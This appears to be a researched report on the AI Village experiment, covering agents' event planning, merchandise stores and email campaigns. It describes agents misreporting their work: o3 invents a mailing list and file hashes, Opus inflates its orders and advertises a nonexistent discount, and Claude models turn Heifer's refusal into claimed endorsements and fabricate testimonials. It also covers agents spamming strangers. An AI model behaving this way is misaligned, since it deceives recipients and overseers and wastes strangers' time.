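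A phone number alone would not have let the agents talk by phone, because they had no way to hear or speak. They would have needed to connect the phone service to one program that turns their text into speech and another that turns the other person's speech into text, and nobody had set this up for them. AI Digest describes Sonnet pressing "call" anyway, on a computer with no audio input or output.

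### Why some registrations succeeded and others failed

By this time the agents had opened their own accounts on Twitter, Canva (a design site) and Etherpad (a shared text editor). They got stuck on other sites, for mostly unrelated reasons.

#### Codes sent by text message

o3 designed an invitation on Partiful, a website for party invitations, but couldn't publish it because Partiful wanted to verify a phone number by text message and the agent had no phone. The same problem can arise when an agent tries to get a phone number in the first place, if the provider asks for an existing number as proof of identity.

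#### Declaring oneself "not a robot"

The Claude models tended to hesitate at the "I'm not a robot" checkbox, which had already stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the fundraiser. The simplest explanation is that the statement is false for a language model. It is also false for o3 and Gemini, but AI Digest mentions this reluctance only for the Claude models.

Anthropic had also deliberately restricted Claude in this area. When it introduced computer use for Claude, shortly before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic described systems for nudging the model away from posting on social media and registering web domains. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic said it was limiting Claude's ability to create accounts or share content on social media and communications platforms, or otherwise impersonate humans.

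Despite these limits, Sonnet had opened its own Twitter account, and by the end of this goal it had posted more than 100 times and had over 400 followers. But in September 2025 Opus still had a note in its memory that read "Cannot create social media accounts (internal restriction)", according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*. The note alone is not enough to tell why. Opus may have run into a safeguard that did not stop Sonnet, or it may have declined once and recorded this as a permanent limitation, in which case it would have stopped trying even on websites where it could have succeeded.

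#### Picture puzzles

An agent that did tick the box could then face a grid of photographs of buses, traffic lights or parking meters, and most of the agents failed this test. The organisers attribute the failures to the agents being bad at understanding images in general, and cite their clumsy drawings as an example. The drawings are indirect evidence, since many people can recognise a bus but can't draw one.

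A May 2025 test of several of the same models provides better evidence. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 types and had agents attempt them in a web browser by looking at screenshots and then clicking, dragging or typing. People solved 93.3%, while o3 solved 40%, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 20%. Each agent went through every type once, so a single puzzle could shift its score by about five percentage points, but the gap between the models and people is much larger than that.

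Recognition was often the easiest task. Every model could pick out a particular animal, but none could slide a puzzle piece into place or click objects in a given order. In one puzzle, o3 worked out that it had to put a dot at the end of a path, but kept clicking near the centre of the picture. In another, it relied on the image file names instead of looking at the images. So an agent could fail because it saw badly, aimed the mouse badly or chose a poor method.

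Luo and colleagues left out plain image classification because simple programs can already do it. The grids of buses and traffic lights are close to that category, so the paper's scores may not apply to them. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* covers these grids more directly, with a later 2025 test of Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. GPT-5 did worst largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out.

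Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the agents in the Village that June. If it could pass more than half of these checks in another setup, poor vision probably doesn't fully explain the Village agents' failures. Slow or inaccurate clicking may have mattered as much.

Some newer models are much better at these puzzles. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested ten types of puzzle on uncluttered pages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 35.4%. The models did worse when the researchers surrounded the puzzles with distracting content, and worse again when they also checked whether the agent's actions were consistent with really solving the puzzle. Better vision and clicking would not have helped o3 with Partiful, though, because it had no phone.

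In June 2025, viewers made up for some of these weaknesses by coaching the agents through CAPTCHAs.

### The mailing list that never existed

The agents also needed guests. o3 told the others that they had a mailing list of 93 people and mentioned a "personal alumni slack" (a group on the workplace chat service Slack), but it had made up both. When o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

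All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. According to AI Digest's machine summary, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files. A SHA-256 hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so nobody can compute one for a file that doesn't exist.

The invention spread partly because of the agents' memories. Binksmith explained that o3 would claim something had happened and the others would write it down, so each had its own record of the "fact". o3 had also appointed itself operations lead. The other agents usually did what it asked, which left them with little protection when it made things up. AI Digest's *o3* counts 192 requests the agent made to others during its time in the Village. They agreed to 96% of these and followed through on 71%.

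The dates are uncertain. The organisers' recap places the search after the choice of park, but in the machine summary viewers were disputing the list on 3 June, a week before that choice. Both accounts could be right if o3 invented the list in early June and the search was most intense the following week. On 13 June Binksmith told the agents categorically that they had not lost any responses to their sign-up form, and that one of them had probably hallucinated the loss before they all recorded it.

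Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own inbox, but got only the other agents and the organisers' help desk. Sonnet's version was similar but also had the addresses of three venues, and o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets. None of these lists contained a group of people who had asked to come. The sign-ups were in the RSVP form, where Opus found eight on 16 June, two days before the event.

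### What people supplied

On 10 June, with eight days left, Binksmith, one of the organisers, told the agents to stop looking for a venue, pick a public park and concentrate on getting people to come. In the interview he called this a suggestion, but the recap and the machine summary describe something closer to an instruction. o3 chose Dolores Park straight away. The agents had shown no sign of considering a park in nearly four weeks, though they might have thought of one eventually.

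The organisers also promised to provide someone to livestream the event, whom Schiavo identifies as a friend of the Village's developers. The agents still had to find a host. Opus emailed two people from the RSVP form, and both agreed. Sonnet had meanwhile asked on Twitter, and Schiavo volunteered on 17 June, the day before the event.

Viewers reminded the agents that they had no budget and told them when the form was broken. Others asked for emails about budgies, encouraged the agents to look at pictures of cats, or posted documents about liberating AI. According to the machine summary, those documents distracted the agents for hours. The open chat both saved and wasted the agents' time, as it had during the fundraiser.

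### The evening, according to Schiavo

Schiavo's account confirms the main facts and adds problems that the organisers leave out. Sonnet answered her offer within 15 minutes and gave her the time, the exact spot in the park and an expected attendance of 20 to 25. It also promised a "comprehensive facilitation guide", which never arrived. In their notes, the agents described Schiavo as their "PRIMARY HOPE", and after 17 minutes without a reply they considered sending an urgent follow-up.

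She then wrote three times in just over an hour but heard nothing until the following evening, because the agents had finished their two hours for the day. They came back online at 6pm on 18 June, and she received the slides at 6:08, less than an hour before the start. By then she had decided to go. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, because the park had poor mobile reception, and used her earphones as a microphone for the stream.

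Schiavo variously puts the audience at "20-odd" and about 25, which is consistent with the organisers' figure of 23. Most were people she knew, including her fiancé and a colleague, or others interested in AI safety. One had flown in from Austin, Texas. Schiavo doesn't say whether she invited anyone, and Sonnet had expected about this many people before she became involved, so it's unclear how many came because of the agents' publicity and how many through friends.

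At the first vote, the audience's choice led to a slide that made no sense. Schiavo asked the agents for help in the chat, and they edited the slides while everyone waited. The organisers credit Opus with the correction, while Schiavo found Sonnet the most helpful at this point. Both accounts could be right if Sonnet dealt with her while Opus changed the text.

In the machine summary, the audience's second vote was to trust Elian's friend Maya, but Schiavo writes that they chose to give up on the rebellion and join the authorities. She counted the votes and read out the next part, so she is more likely to be right. Both accounts end with Elian awakening everyone's sensitivity to flux.

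Afterwards the agents tried to order cheese pizza for Schiavo, going from one delivery site to another without a credit card. While they were still trying, a man from a running group nearby offered the audience some leftover cheese pizzas. Schiavo and the organisers counted three, and a viewer who was there counted two. They all agree that the agents had nothing to do with the offer.

The agents sent the attendees a survey about the story and cake flavours, and began planning a second gathering. Schiavo offered to buy the cake and put up $100 for other supplies, and her organisation, Eleos AI Research, offered $250. An encore picnic took place, according to the recap.

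The agents also surveyed attendees about who should lead the Village next. o3 announced that it had won, without having looked at the responses. Sonnet checked them and found that people had voted for the agents to take turns.

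## The merchandise stores, summer 2025

After working together on the story event, the agents competed against each other in their next goal, which the organisers started on 26 June 2025 (Day 86). Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each had to open an online merchandise store, and the store with the highest profit would win. They worked on it for 31 hours, ending on 15 July (Day 105). All four made sales, though two of them didn't know it, and Opus won with a profit of $126.

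### Selling without stock

A normal shop has to buy T-shirts before it can sell them, and the agents had no money. They could sell anyway because of print-on-demand, in which a company makes each item only after a customer has paid for it. All four agents ended up with Printful and its free ready-made shops, called Quick Stores. A sale works like this:

1. The seller uploads a design, chooses a product to print it on and sets a retail price.
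2. A customer orders from the seller's page and pays that price plus shipping.
3. Printful prints the item, packs it and sends it to the customer.
4. Printful keeps its own charge for the product, and the rest is the seller's profit. If Printful charges $14 for a shirt that sells for $20, for example, the seller earns $6.

The seller pays nothing in advance and, according to Printful's *Quick Stores*, can open a shop without entering a payment method. An agent can do its share of the work entirely in a web browser.

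The shop still has to be in the name of a person or a company, and the agents had Binksmith's details for such cases. According to Printful, the sign-up form asks for a store name, a web address, a default markup and a country of tax residence. Printful sends the profits to a bank account once a month if they exceed $25. It only accepts sellers who are US tax residents and only ships these orders to US addresses, which means many of the Village's viewers abroad could not have bought anything.

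### Opening the stores

Opus and Sonnet went straight to Printful, where viewers solved the CAPTCHAs for them. Opus then found that the "Create store" button did nothing. According to *Create your own merch store*, AI Digest's machine-generated summary of the contest, Opus spent more than 75 minutes clicking, searching the browser console and trying other platforms. On Day 90 a viewer called paleink pointed out that its store name was too long. Opus changed the name to "AIV Store" and published its first product. About an hour and a quarter later it reported its first sale, of AI Village stickers.

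o3 tried Redbubble, another print-on-demand company, and was stuck on CAPTCHAs within half an hour of the start. It apparently never got an account there. It had a store of its own only around Day 98, a week before the end, with two products in it.

Gemini first compared Printful with a rival, Printify. Printify offered higher profit margins, but Gemini expected more consistent quality from Printful because Printful does its own printing. Gemini then had trouble with the sign-up form and blamed Firefox's password manager, but the organisers say the password manager wasn't the cause. Gemini's store opened 13 days before the end of the contest, a few days after Opus's.

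The organisers closed the chat to viewers partway through, some time after paleink's advice. By then Opus and Sonnet had opened stores with viewers' help. o3 still had to open one without viewers, and Gemini either had to do the same or had only just opened its store. The two Claude models finished first and second, but their head start had little to do with how well they could run a shop.

Although they were now rivals, the agents kept sharing technical fixes. They wrote troubleshooting guides together and set up shared Google Drive folders for the guides.

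### Gemini's misclicks

Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed nearly all its difficulties on bugs. In its account of the contest, it wrote that Printful's "Publish" button stopped responding and that a drawing program opened whenever it tried to continue. Later it could not reach its design files, and then its terminal (the window for typed commands), browser and Gmail all failed.

The organisers published Gemini's article with corrective notes, in which they explain that most of the "bugs" were Gemini clicking in the wrong place or filling in forms incorrectly. A real fault in the scaffold had also affected the terminal. The organisers had reason to be careful, because the day after the story event they had asked all four agents to describe it, and three had largely made things up.

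Gemini emailed the organisers' help desk and ignored the reply. On 9 July (Day 99) it published an article titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a website for posting articles instantly. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes from the article, in which Gemini wrote that its machine was in "advanced, cascading failure", that it was completely isolated, and that it needed a human to intervene.

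The next day Miller, one of the organisers, and Schiavo, the volunteer who had read the story aloud in Dolores Park, came to help. The chat was closed, so Miller set up a way for the two of them to write in it. Gemini kept going back to its inbox, and they had to remind it that two people were waiting to talk to it. Miller found that Gemini was clicking on the wrong things because it was misusing a tool that gives the exact position of a button on the screen. After a restart, Gemini had a working computer again.

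When Schiavo asked how it was feeling, Gemini replied that it was relieved but anxious about the time it had lost. Schiavo warns against taking such statements at face value. Gemini's request for help had brought someone, and she suggests that the model had learned in training that writing "help me" often brings someone who makes the result better.

Gemini wrote that it then had only a day left to list its T-shirt. The organisers corrected this too, saying it uploaded the shirt with five days to spare. That would put the upload on the day of Miller's visit or the day after, so the repair probably enabled Gemini to list the shirt. The repair can't explain how Gemini opened the store, which had already been running for about a week. Towards the end, Gemini also tried to open a shop on Redbubble, but as far as the organisers know, it failed.

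Gemini's memory made the problem harder to fix. Tekofsky explains in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* that an agent that has recorded 37 interface errors will assume its next misclick is another one. If a person tells it that it clicked in the wrong place, that correction is only one entry in its memory against the 37 errors. Gemini's complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

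Gemini still had this problem a year later. By July 2026 it was convinced that an adversary was working against it through its computer. The other agents talked it out of this belief in nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, but it kept misclicking and went back to calling the results bugs.

### Squirrels, bears and goldfish

While the chat was open, viewers also influenced what the agents tried to sell. On Day 87, users such as BearSquirrel, SEC Squirrel and POTUS_live began posting invented market news. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears by 35%, that goldfish had risen by 9,872%, and that the European Union had banned squirrel merchandise over an eavesdropping scandal.

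Gemini had planned to design a neural network blooming like a flower, but within half an hour it switched to a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. It later described the switch as adapting to clear market demand. When the news moved on to goldfish, Gemini stayed with the bear. According to AI Digest, Sonnet also made a shirt with the words "AI VILLAGE SQUIRREL SQUAD". However, the organisers say that Gemini was the only agent to sell something based on the fake news, so Sonnet may never have put its shirt on sale.

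The joke may not have hurt sales, because the people most likely to buy a shirt from an AI agent were the ones posting about bears. But Gemini took the percentages literally when it could have checked them with a web search.

Another viewer suggested that Opus behave like a "dark overlord". For days Opus wrote to the other agents about its villainous empire and minions, until Binksmith asked it to stop.

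### Advertising the stores

Opus did most of its advertising on Telegraph, which lets writers publish without an account, email verification or any other check. This suited Opus, whose memory two months later still listed social media accounts as something it could not create. Opus published more than 25 articles during the contest, while o3 published three.

Many of Opus's articles were about its own sales. One explained "Why 47% of Orders Happen 5:42-7:51 PM", and another presented order number 20 as the most important purchase in the Village's history. If Opus wrote the two at about the same time, it had counted 19 orders, and the 47% was only nine of them, which is very little evidence for an evening rush.

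The Village was running from 11am to 1pm in San Francisco, which in summer is 6pm to 8pm in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the default on many computers. If the times in Opus's figures were in UTC, its customers were mostly buying while the agents were working and viewers were watching. That would fit with what Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, that viewers often served as the agents' customers.

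Opus then announced a "mystery discount". It had noticed some odd prices, concluded that customers were somehow getting 38.5% off, and wrote that this was causing a frenzy with nine orders in one hour. o3 went through the checkout in Opus's store, found no such discount and published an article on Telegraph saying so. Opus responded by presenting the article as part of the mystery. It had also been advertising the discount codes FINAL5 and, later, FLASH20.

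Sonnet designed Japanese-themed products and emailed influencers to promote them. At least some of the messages bounced because they were sent to "influencer.jp", which is not a real domain. Sonnet also believed it had a Google Ads campaign, but the campaign never started, and on Day 93 the agents learned they had no money for advertising.

o3 spent days trying to post on Reddit, where an automatic moderation program removed every attempt. Hacker News locked it out with a warning about CAPTCHA abuse. o3's predecessor, o1, had lost its Reddit account during the fundraiser, so this was the second OpenAI model to get nowhere on the site.

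According to the machine summary, Opus won because of the volume of its articles and a burst of early customers. The early customers are a plausible reason, but there is no evidence that the articles helped, because nobody seems to have known how many people read them or where the buyers came from. If o3's store really opened around Day 98, it got eight orders in about a week, or a little over one a day, with three articles and no working Reddit posts. Opus had averaged about 1.6 orders a day since Day 90.

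### What the stores earned

Binksmith looked through the agents' Printful accounts and posted the results on 16 July, the day after the contest ended. AI Digest reproduces his message, which gives the revenue, profit and number of orders for each store. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Revenue per order | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
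| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | $23.50 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | $24.75 | $8.50 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | $13.88 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | $26.50 | $5.50 |
| All four | 44 | $979 | $255 | $22.25 | $5.80 |

Opus won because it had more orders than the other three agents together, though it made less per order than Sonnet or Gemini. Sonnet made the most per order and would have beaten Opus with 15 orders at that rate. This is surprising because the machine summary describes Sonnet as competing on price, with T-shirts at $14.99, yet its average order brought in nearly $10 more than that. Some customers may have bought several items, or Sonnet may have charged more at other times.

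o3's orders were small but its margin was good. It kept 35% of its revenue, about the same as Sonnet, while Opus kept 22% and Gemini 21%. With so few orders, one customer who bought a hoodie or three shirts could change any of these averages.

Tekofsky's review of the year gives $200 as the amount the agents made from merchandise, and elsewhere as their sales. Both figures are too low. Binksmith reports a profit of $255 and revenue of $979, and his figures are more reliable because he read them from the accounts at the end of the contest, while hers is a round number in an overview of 16 goals. Tekofsky also describes what the agents achieved after the chat closed, including the merchandise sales, as almost fully autonomous. This overstates the stores' autonomy, because viewers got Opus and Sonnet past the CAPTCHAs, a viewer found the fault in Opus's form, and Miller repaired Gemini's computer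 after the chat had closed.

### Why the machine summary has different numbers

The machine summary agrees with Binksmith about the winner and about Sonnet, but not about the rest:

| Agent | Machine summary | Printful accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 40 orders | 24 orders |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 orders | 8 orders |
| o3 | No sales | 8 orders |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never listed a product | 4 orders |

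The Printful accounts are a better source than the summary. Printful needs a correct list of orders to know what to print and where to send it, and Binksmith read that list himself. The summary is based on the agents' chat messages. It probably matches what the agents believed quite closely, but three of the four were wrong about their own stores.

o3 and Gemini had apparently not looked at their order pages for some time. On the last day o3 even tried to buy something from its own store so that it would have at least one sale, but could not enter the payment details before the deadline. It already had eight. Gemini had written so much about being unable to publish anything that the summary has it watching helplessly until the end, although the organisers confirm that its shirt had been online for days.

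Opus's mistake is harder to explain. Binksmith thought Opus had misread the interface. According to the machine summary of the following days, Opus took "(4) Orders" in the browser tab's title for the total, when it meant orders still being processed. That would have made its count too low rather than too high, unless it kept adding the number to its total. Tekofsky describes Opus as habitually inflating its results twofold or more. Here its count was off by about two thirds.

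The summary also misdates o3's article about the discount, placing it on Day 109, four days after the contest ended. Gemini's account places it on Day 104, which fits the other events.

The next machine summary, which covers the two days of holiday after the contest, has all the right totals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both summaries, but it had correct figures for the second because Binksmith had by then posted the results in the chat.

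### Shirts in one size

The organisers reopened the chat for the holiday and told the agents they could do what they liked with their stores. Within about 20 minutes of the results, viewers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. A viewer called RadicalWasp had bought one that was available only in extra small and couldn't wear it.

A seller creating a shirt on Printful has to click a separate button for each size from XS to 5XL. The agents did not understand this and ran their stores for up to two weeks without noticing that sizes were missing. They must have lost sales, since most visitors would not have found a shirt that fitted, but nobody knows how many. Viewers noticed the problem and could have reported it earlier, but the organisers had closed the chat to find out how well the agents would do without advice.

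The agents spent most of the two days on repairs. Opus announced that it had added all the sizes to one shirt, but a viewer told it that only 5XL had been saved. Printful had also set a different price for each size, from $32 for a small to $36 for a 5XL. Someone named in the summary as Zaki, possibly Miller, told Opus to type 20 in the price column, and this finally worked.

Gemini reported a "critical" fault to the help desk because the "Continue" button did not respond when it tried to set a price. paleink, who had also solved Opus's problem with the store name, found that Gemini was trying to sell shirts for less than Printful charged to make them, which the site did not allow. The unresponsive "Publish" button during the contest could have had a similar cause, but Gemini was misclicking so often that it's hard to tell.

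o3 wanted to analyse its sales. Miller told it that there was a button for exporting the data, but o3 searched for hours, including in the code of the page, and decided that the feature did not exist. It then began writing a small program to record which links brought people to its store. This would have been useful three weeks earlier, when the agents were choosing where to advertise.

Gemini suggested giving its $22 to a project that makes web browsers more stable. Under Printful's current rules, Gemini could not have withdrawn the money straight away, because Printful only pays out amounts over $25.

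## Mass emails to strangers, autumn and winter 2025

After August 2025 the agents could no longer ask viewers for help in the chat, but several of their goals still required finding subjects for an experiment, users for a website and players for a game. Most of the places where they looked, such as Reddit and Discord, blocked them, but they could still send email. Each agent had a Gmail account from the organisers and could write to any address, including one it had made up, without registering or passing a verification check.

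Between September and December the agents sent, or tried to send, several hundred emails to professors, charities, journalists, health organisations and programmers. Hardly anyone replied. Many of the emails contained invented claims. In December several well-known recipients objected so strongly that the organisers banned unsolicited email.

### An experiment without its conditions

On 8 September (Day 160) the organisers asked the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects within two weeks. The agents chose to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a machine-generated summary of this goal, they planned 18 conditions. In each condition, some of the participants would judge a different version of the AI. Each version had to appear in five scenarios,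 so the agents needed 90 texts. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that they also needed 126 participants, seven per condition.

The early drafts promised participants things the agents couldn't provide. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet inventing rooms and time slots for in-person sessions, and GPT-5 writing a survey that promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board. GPT-5 never shared its survey. The organisers sent three messages to keep the agents from misleading people about money, confidentiality and ethics approval. They also reminded the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers.

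Opus then built a simpler survey on Typeform, a site for online forms. The free version accepted only ten responses, so Miller, one of the organisers, paid for an upgrade at $59 a month.

Recruiting went badly almost everywhere. Twitter had suspended some of the agents' accounts, the chat platform Discord showed them CAPTCHAs they couldn't solve, and Reddit blocked their network. o3 tried to open an account on Hacker News but overlooked the "not a robot" box, then waited an hour for a confirmation email that never came. When it went back and ticked the box, it got an audio puzzle it couldn't solve. A human helper posted the survey on one of the eight Discord servers the agents had picked.

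The sources disagree about the emails. According to AI Digest, Opus wrote personal messages to more than 25 professors at MIT, Stanford and other American universities, and almost none responded. Tekofsky credits Sonnet with the recruitment, saying it ran a large email campaign and then posted on Twitter. Sonnet had made up most of its addresses, though one message was meant for Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

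The survey got 39 responses. Neither source gives a breakdown by channel, but the Twitter post probably brought in more of them than the emails did, since Sonnet had hundreds of followers there and most of its emails weren't reaching anyone. The respondents were mostly men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees, which would also fit people who follow an AI project on Twitter.

On the last day, Opus exported the data and found no record of which condition each participant had been in. The survey had asked for the last digit of each participant's year of birth, which was supposed to determine the condition, but Opus had never built the step that used it, so everyone got the same version. Without different conditions, the survey would not have been an experiment even if the agents had recruited all 126 participants they wanted, instead of 31% of them.

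### How a refusal became an endorsement

From 20 October the agents had two weeks to reduce global poverty as much as they could. They built a benefits screener, a website that asks about a person's circumstances and lists the public benefits they may be able to claim. Opus 4.1's version worked and covered six countries and more than 15 programmes.

The agents meant to launch it on Reddit. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), they had prepared posts for particular communities and a way to track clicks before they found that Reddit was still blocking their network. xAI's Grok 4 asked for a human helper, but none came. The next day Miller told the agents that there might be no helpers, and three more agents ran into the same block.

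Gemini 2.5 Pro then told everyone to drop Reddit and email charities. By the end of that day, 28 October, the agents had contacted more than 50 organisations, including GiveDirectly, Oxfam and BRAC. Gemini couldn't take part because its screen had frozen, and it spent days trying to reach its inbox with typed commands. The others sent reminders with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines and wrote to a second group of organisations, bringing the total to at least 60 to 70 emails.

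The only charity that answered was Heifer International, which gives livestock to poor families. The summary's opening line lists zero responses, but the text below it mentions a polite refusal from Heifer. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organisers' study of these emails, reports two refusals, sent by different people at Heifer to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Opus understood its refusal. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that since Heifer had answered politely, it must have read and reviewed the screener. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that they could use this as "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the four Claude models then made more and more of it:

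- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the screener valuable and that a senior director had tested it. It told GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the site loaded, which o3 had done.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener, and that one or two other charities were about to.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that Heifer had highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programmes.
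- Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had validated the screener and was deploying it globally.

The last of these is the strangest, because Opus's memory contained both its own refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim, and it could see both whenever it wrote an email. Tekofsky calls this doublethink, and found nothing in Opus's reasoning to suggest that it noticed the contradiction.

The mistake also appears in the Village's own machine-generated summary of the goal, according to which Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Heifer had said only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

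### The puzzle game

On 3 November the organisers asked the agents to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents built Connections Daily, a copy of a *New York Times* game in which players sort 16 words into four groups, and spent most of the first week getting it online. From 10 November, after being advised to stop waiting and make the game popular, they sent 120 to 150 emails in five days, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*. Recipients included games journalists, schools, technology publications and the wellness programmes of healthcare companies.

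The agents were proudest of the healthcare emails. Haiku 4.5 had sent 60 of them, mostly to role addresses such as one beginning "wellness@", and none bounced. Six of the 29 emails that Opus had sent to technology and games addresses bounced. The agents used these results to draw up an "Email Reliability Matrix" of the kinds of address that worked best. But an email that doesn't bounce may still not have reached anyone, because some mail systems accept messages to addresses that don't exist, and a shared inbox may have no regular reader.

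The game had about 25 visitors. The agents attributed between 45% and 57% of the traffic to their emails, which would be 11 to 14 people. They also reported that 29% of the healthcare emails had led to a click, or about 17 out of 60. These figures can't both be right unless some people visited more than once, and agents testing their own links could have inflated either one. Visitors stayed for three minutes on average, so a few of them probably played the game.

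### What the organisers found in the emails

Tekofsky's study, published on 21 November, covers the emails for both the screener and the game. The four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in just over two weeks. Most contained factual errors or invented claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

The total is well above the combined 180 to 220 in the two machine summaries, perhaps because the summaries leave out some of the follow-ups. The figure of a few dozen is also hard to reconcile with the 83 "deliveries" that Haiku and Opus counted for the game alone. Tekofsky is the better source on both points because she read the emails.

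She checked the emails against the replies the agents received, the agents' memories, and the reasoning they wrote down before acting. She says "the majority" were false but doesn't give an exact share or a rule for what counted as false.

The game emails are useful evidence because their false claims didn't start with a misunderstood refusal. Most of the agents began truthfully and started making false claims after five to ten emails. Haiku wrote that major healthcare organisations across the country had deployed the game, and Opus that many teachers were already using it as a warm-up. 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers and figures for the number of players. Its reasoning at that point contained only a note that such figures would "demonstrate relevance". Sonnet 4.5 made things up from its first emails. It told the makers of a gaming channel that it had followed them "for years",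 although it had joined the Village only six weeks earlier, according to AI Digest's timeline.

Models from other companies sent too few emails for a fair comparison. GPT-5 sent seven, which contained the same kinds of made-up claims, and o3 sent none. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky tentatively names it the most honest agent in the Village. But most of the Claude models would also have looked fairly honest if they had stopped after seven emails.

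At that time the organisers had not seen an agent state an intention to deceive and then act on it. They later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning from 2025, and Tekofsky reports that they found 64 cases, about one for every 1,700 summaries, in which an agent planned to fabricate something and then did it. The fabrications included fake web addresses and claims about actions the agent had never taken. The count is little help in assessing emails like the ones citing Heifer, because the agents that wrote them never stated a plan to fabricate anything.

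The organisers did not stop the emails in November. The original text of the study, which Willison quotes, said it was somewhat reassuring that the made-up addresses had luckily protected people. The organisers later changed "sent" to "attempted to send".

### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On 22 December Binksmith asked the ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. Each act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. He also urged the agents to try many different things at once.

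The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 to programmers and Haiku 4.5 sent 24, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), and one of the Sonnet models soon began writing to craft bloggers. The agents had a strict procedure, "Law M", for proving that an email had gone out. They looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice, then checked that the Sent folder had one more email than before.

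By Christmas Day the agents had recorded 157 acts, though it's unclear whether this was Haiku's own count or everyone's. They had one confirmed thank-you, from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, who replied warmly about her chair-caning business, so their score by Binksmith's rule was about one. GPT-5.2 told The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, that no reply was needed, so that email was very unlikely to count.

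In the autumn, most of the agents' emails had not reached people because the agents were incompetent. This time they wrote to real addresses, and Opus 4.5, a more capable agent, did reach people. Programmers who work on public code often leave an email address in the record of their changes, and Opus 4.5 had learned to find it even when the person's profile hid it.

On Christmas morning, Opus 4.5 wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, the creator of the programming language C#, at 10:14, to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28, and to Rob Pike, a co-creator of Go, at 10:43. Meanwhile, Haiku thanked some of the best-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

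### The complaints

Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky, swore at the people responsible and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." The email had praised him for showing that the best solutions come from removing complexity. Pike accused the industry behind it of wrecking the planet and society, and was outraged that its "vile machines" had thanked him for striving for simpler software.

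Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received an email from Haiku and responded by publishing a sarcastic thank-you letter, *Thanks AI!* In it, he blamed AI companies for taking people's creative work, eliminating entry-level jobs and raising electricity prices, among other things. He described the email as expressing "an emotion unfelt" and expected AI agents to flood every remaining channel of communication in the same way.

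Neither man directed his anger at Sage. The emails were signed with the names of Anthropic's models, and Willison saw several people blame Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. But the signature on Pike's email also included the AI Village's name and a link to its website, with a notice underneath that the sender was an AI system. This was more honest than the human names the agents had used with venues in June.

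Two recipients replied to Opus directly. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop." Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on the web software React, told it that spamming people was not a kindness and asked it to confirm that it had raised the subject with the other agents.

According to the machine summary, Opus found both complaints at 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day. That can't be right for van Rossum's, because the log Willison recovered shows that Opus didn't email him until 18:28. Opus almost certainly read them a day later, since one agent commented that the complaints validated Binksmith's "new policy", which dates from 26 December. So the organisers seem to have acted on the public reaction before the agents had read the private complaints.

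Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) is sympathetic to Pike but notes that he had helped create one of the first such nuisances. In the 1980s he designed Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted computer-generated text in an online discussion group for single people. It picked each word based on which words had followed the previous two in other people's posts, and many readers thought it was a person.

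### Willison's criticism and Binksmith's reply

Willison couldn't easily find the email in the Village's replay, so he saved all the data the page loaded and had an AI coding tool search it to reconstruct how Opus had sent the email.

Besides objecting to the email's tone, he thought it was irresponsible to let agents send unsolicited email to real people without a human reviewing it first. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He thought the organisers' November study of errors and lies missed this point, because agents will obviously make mistakes.

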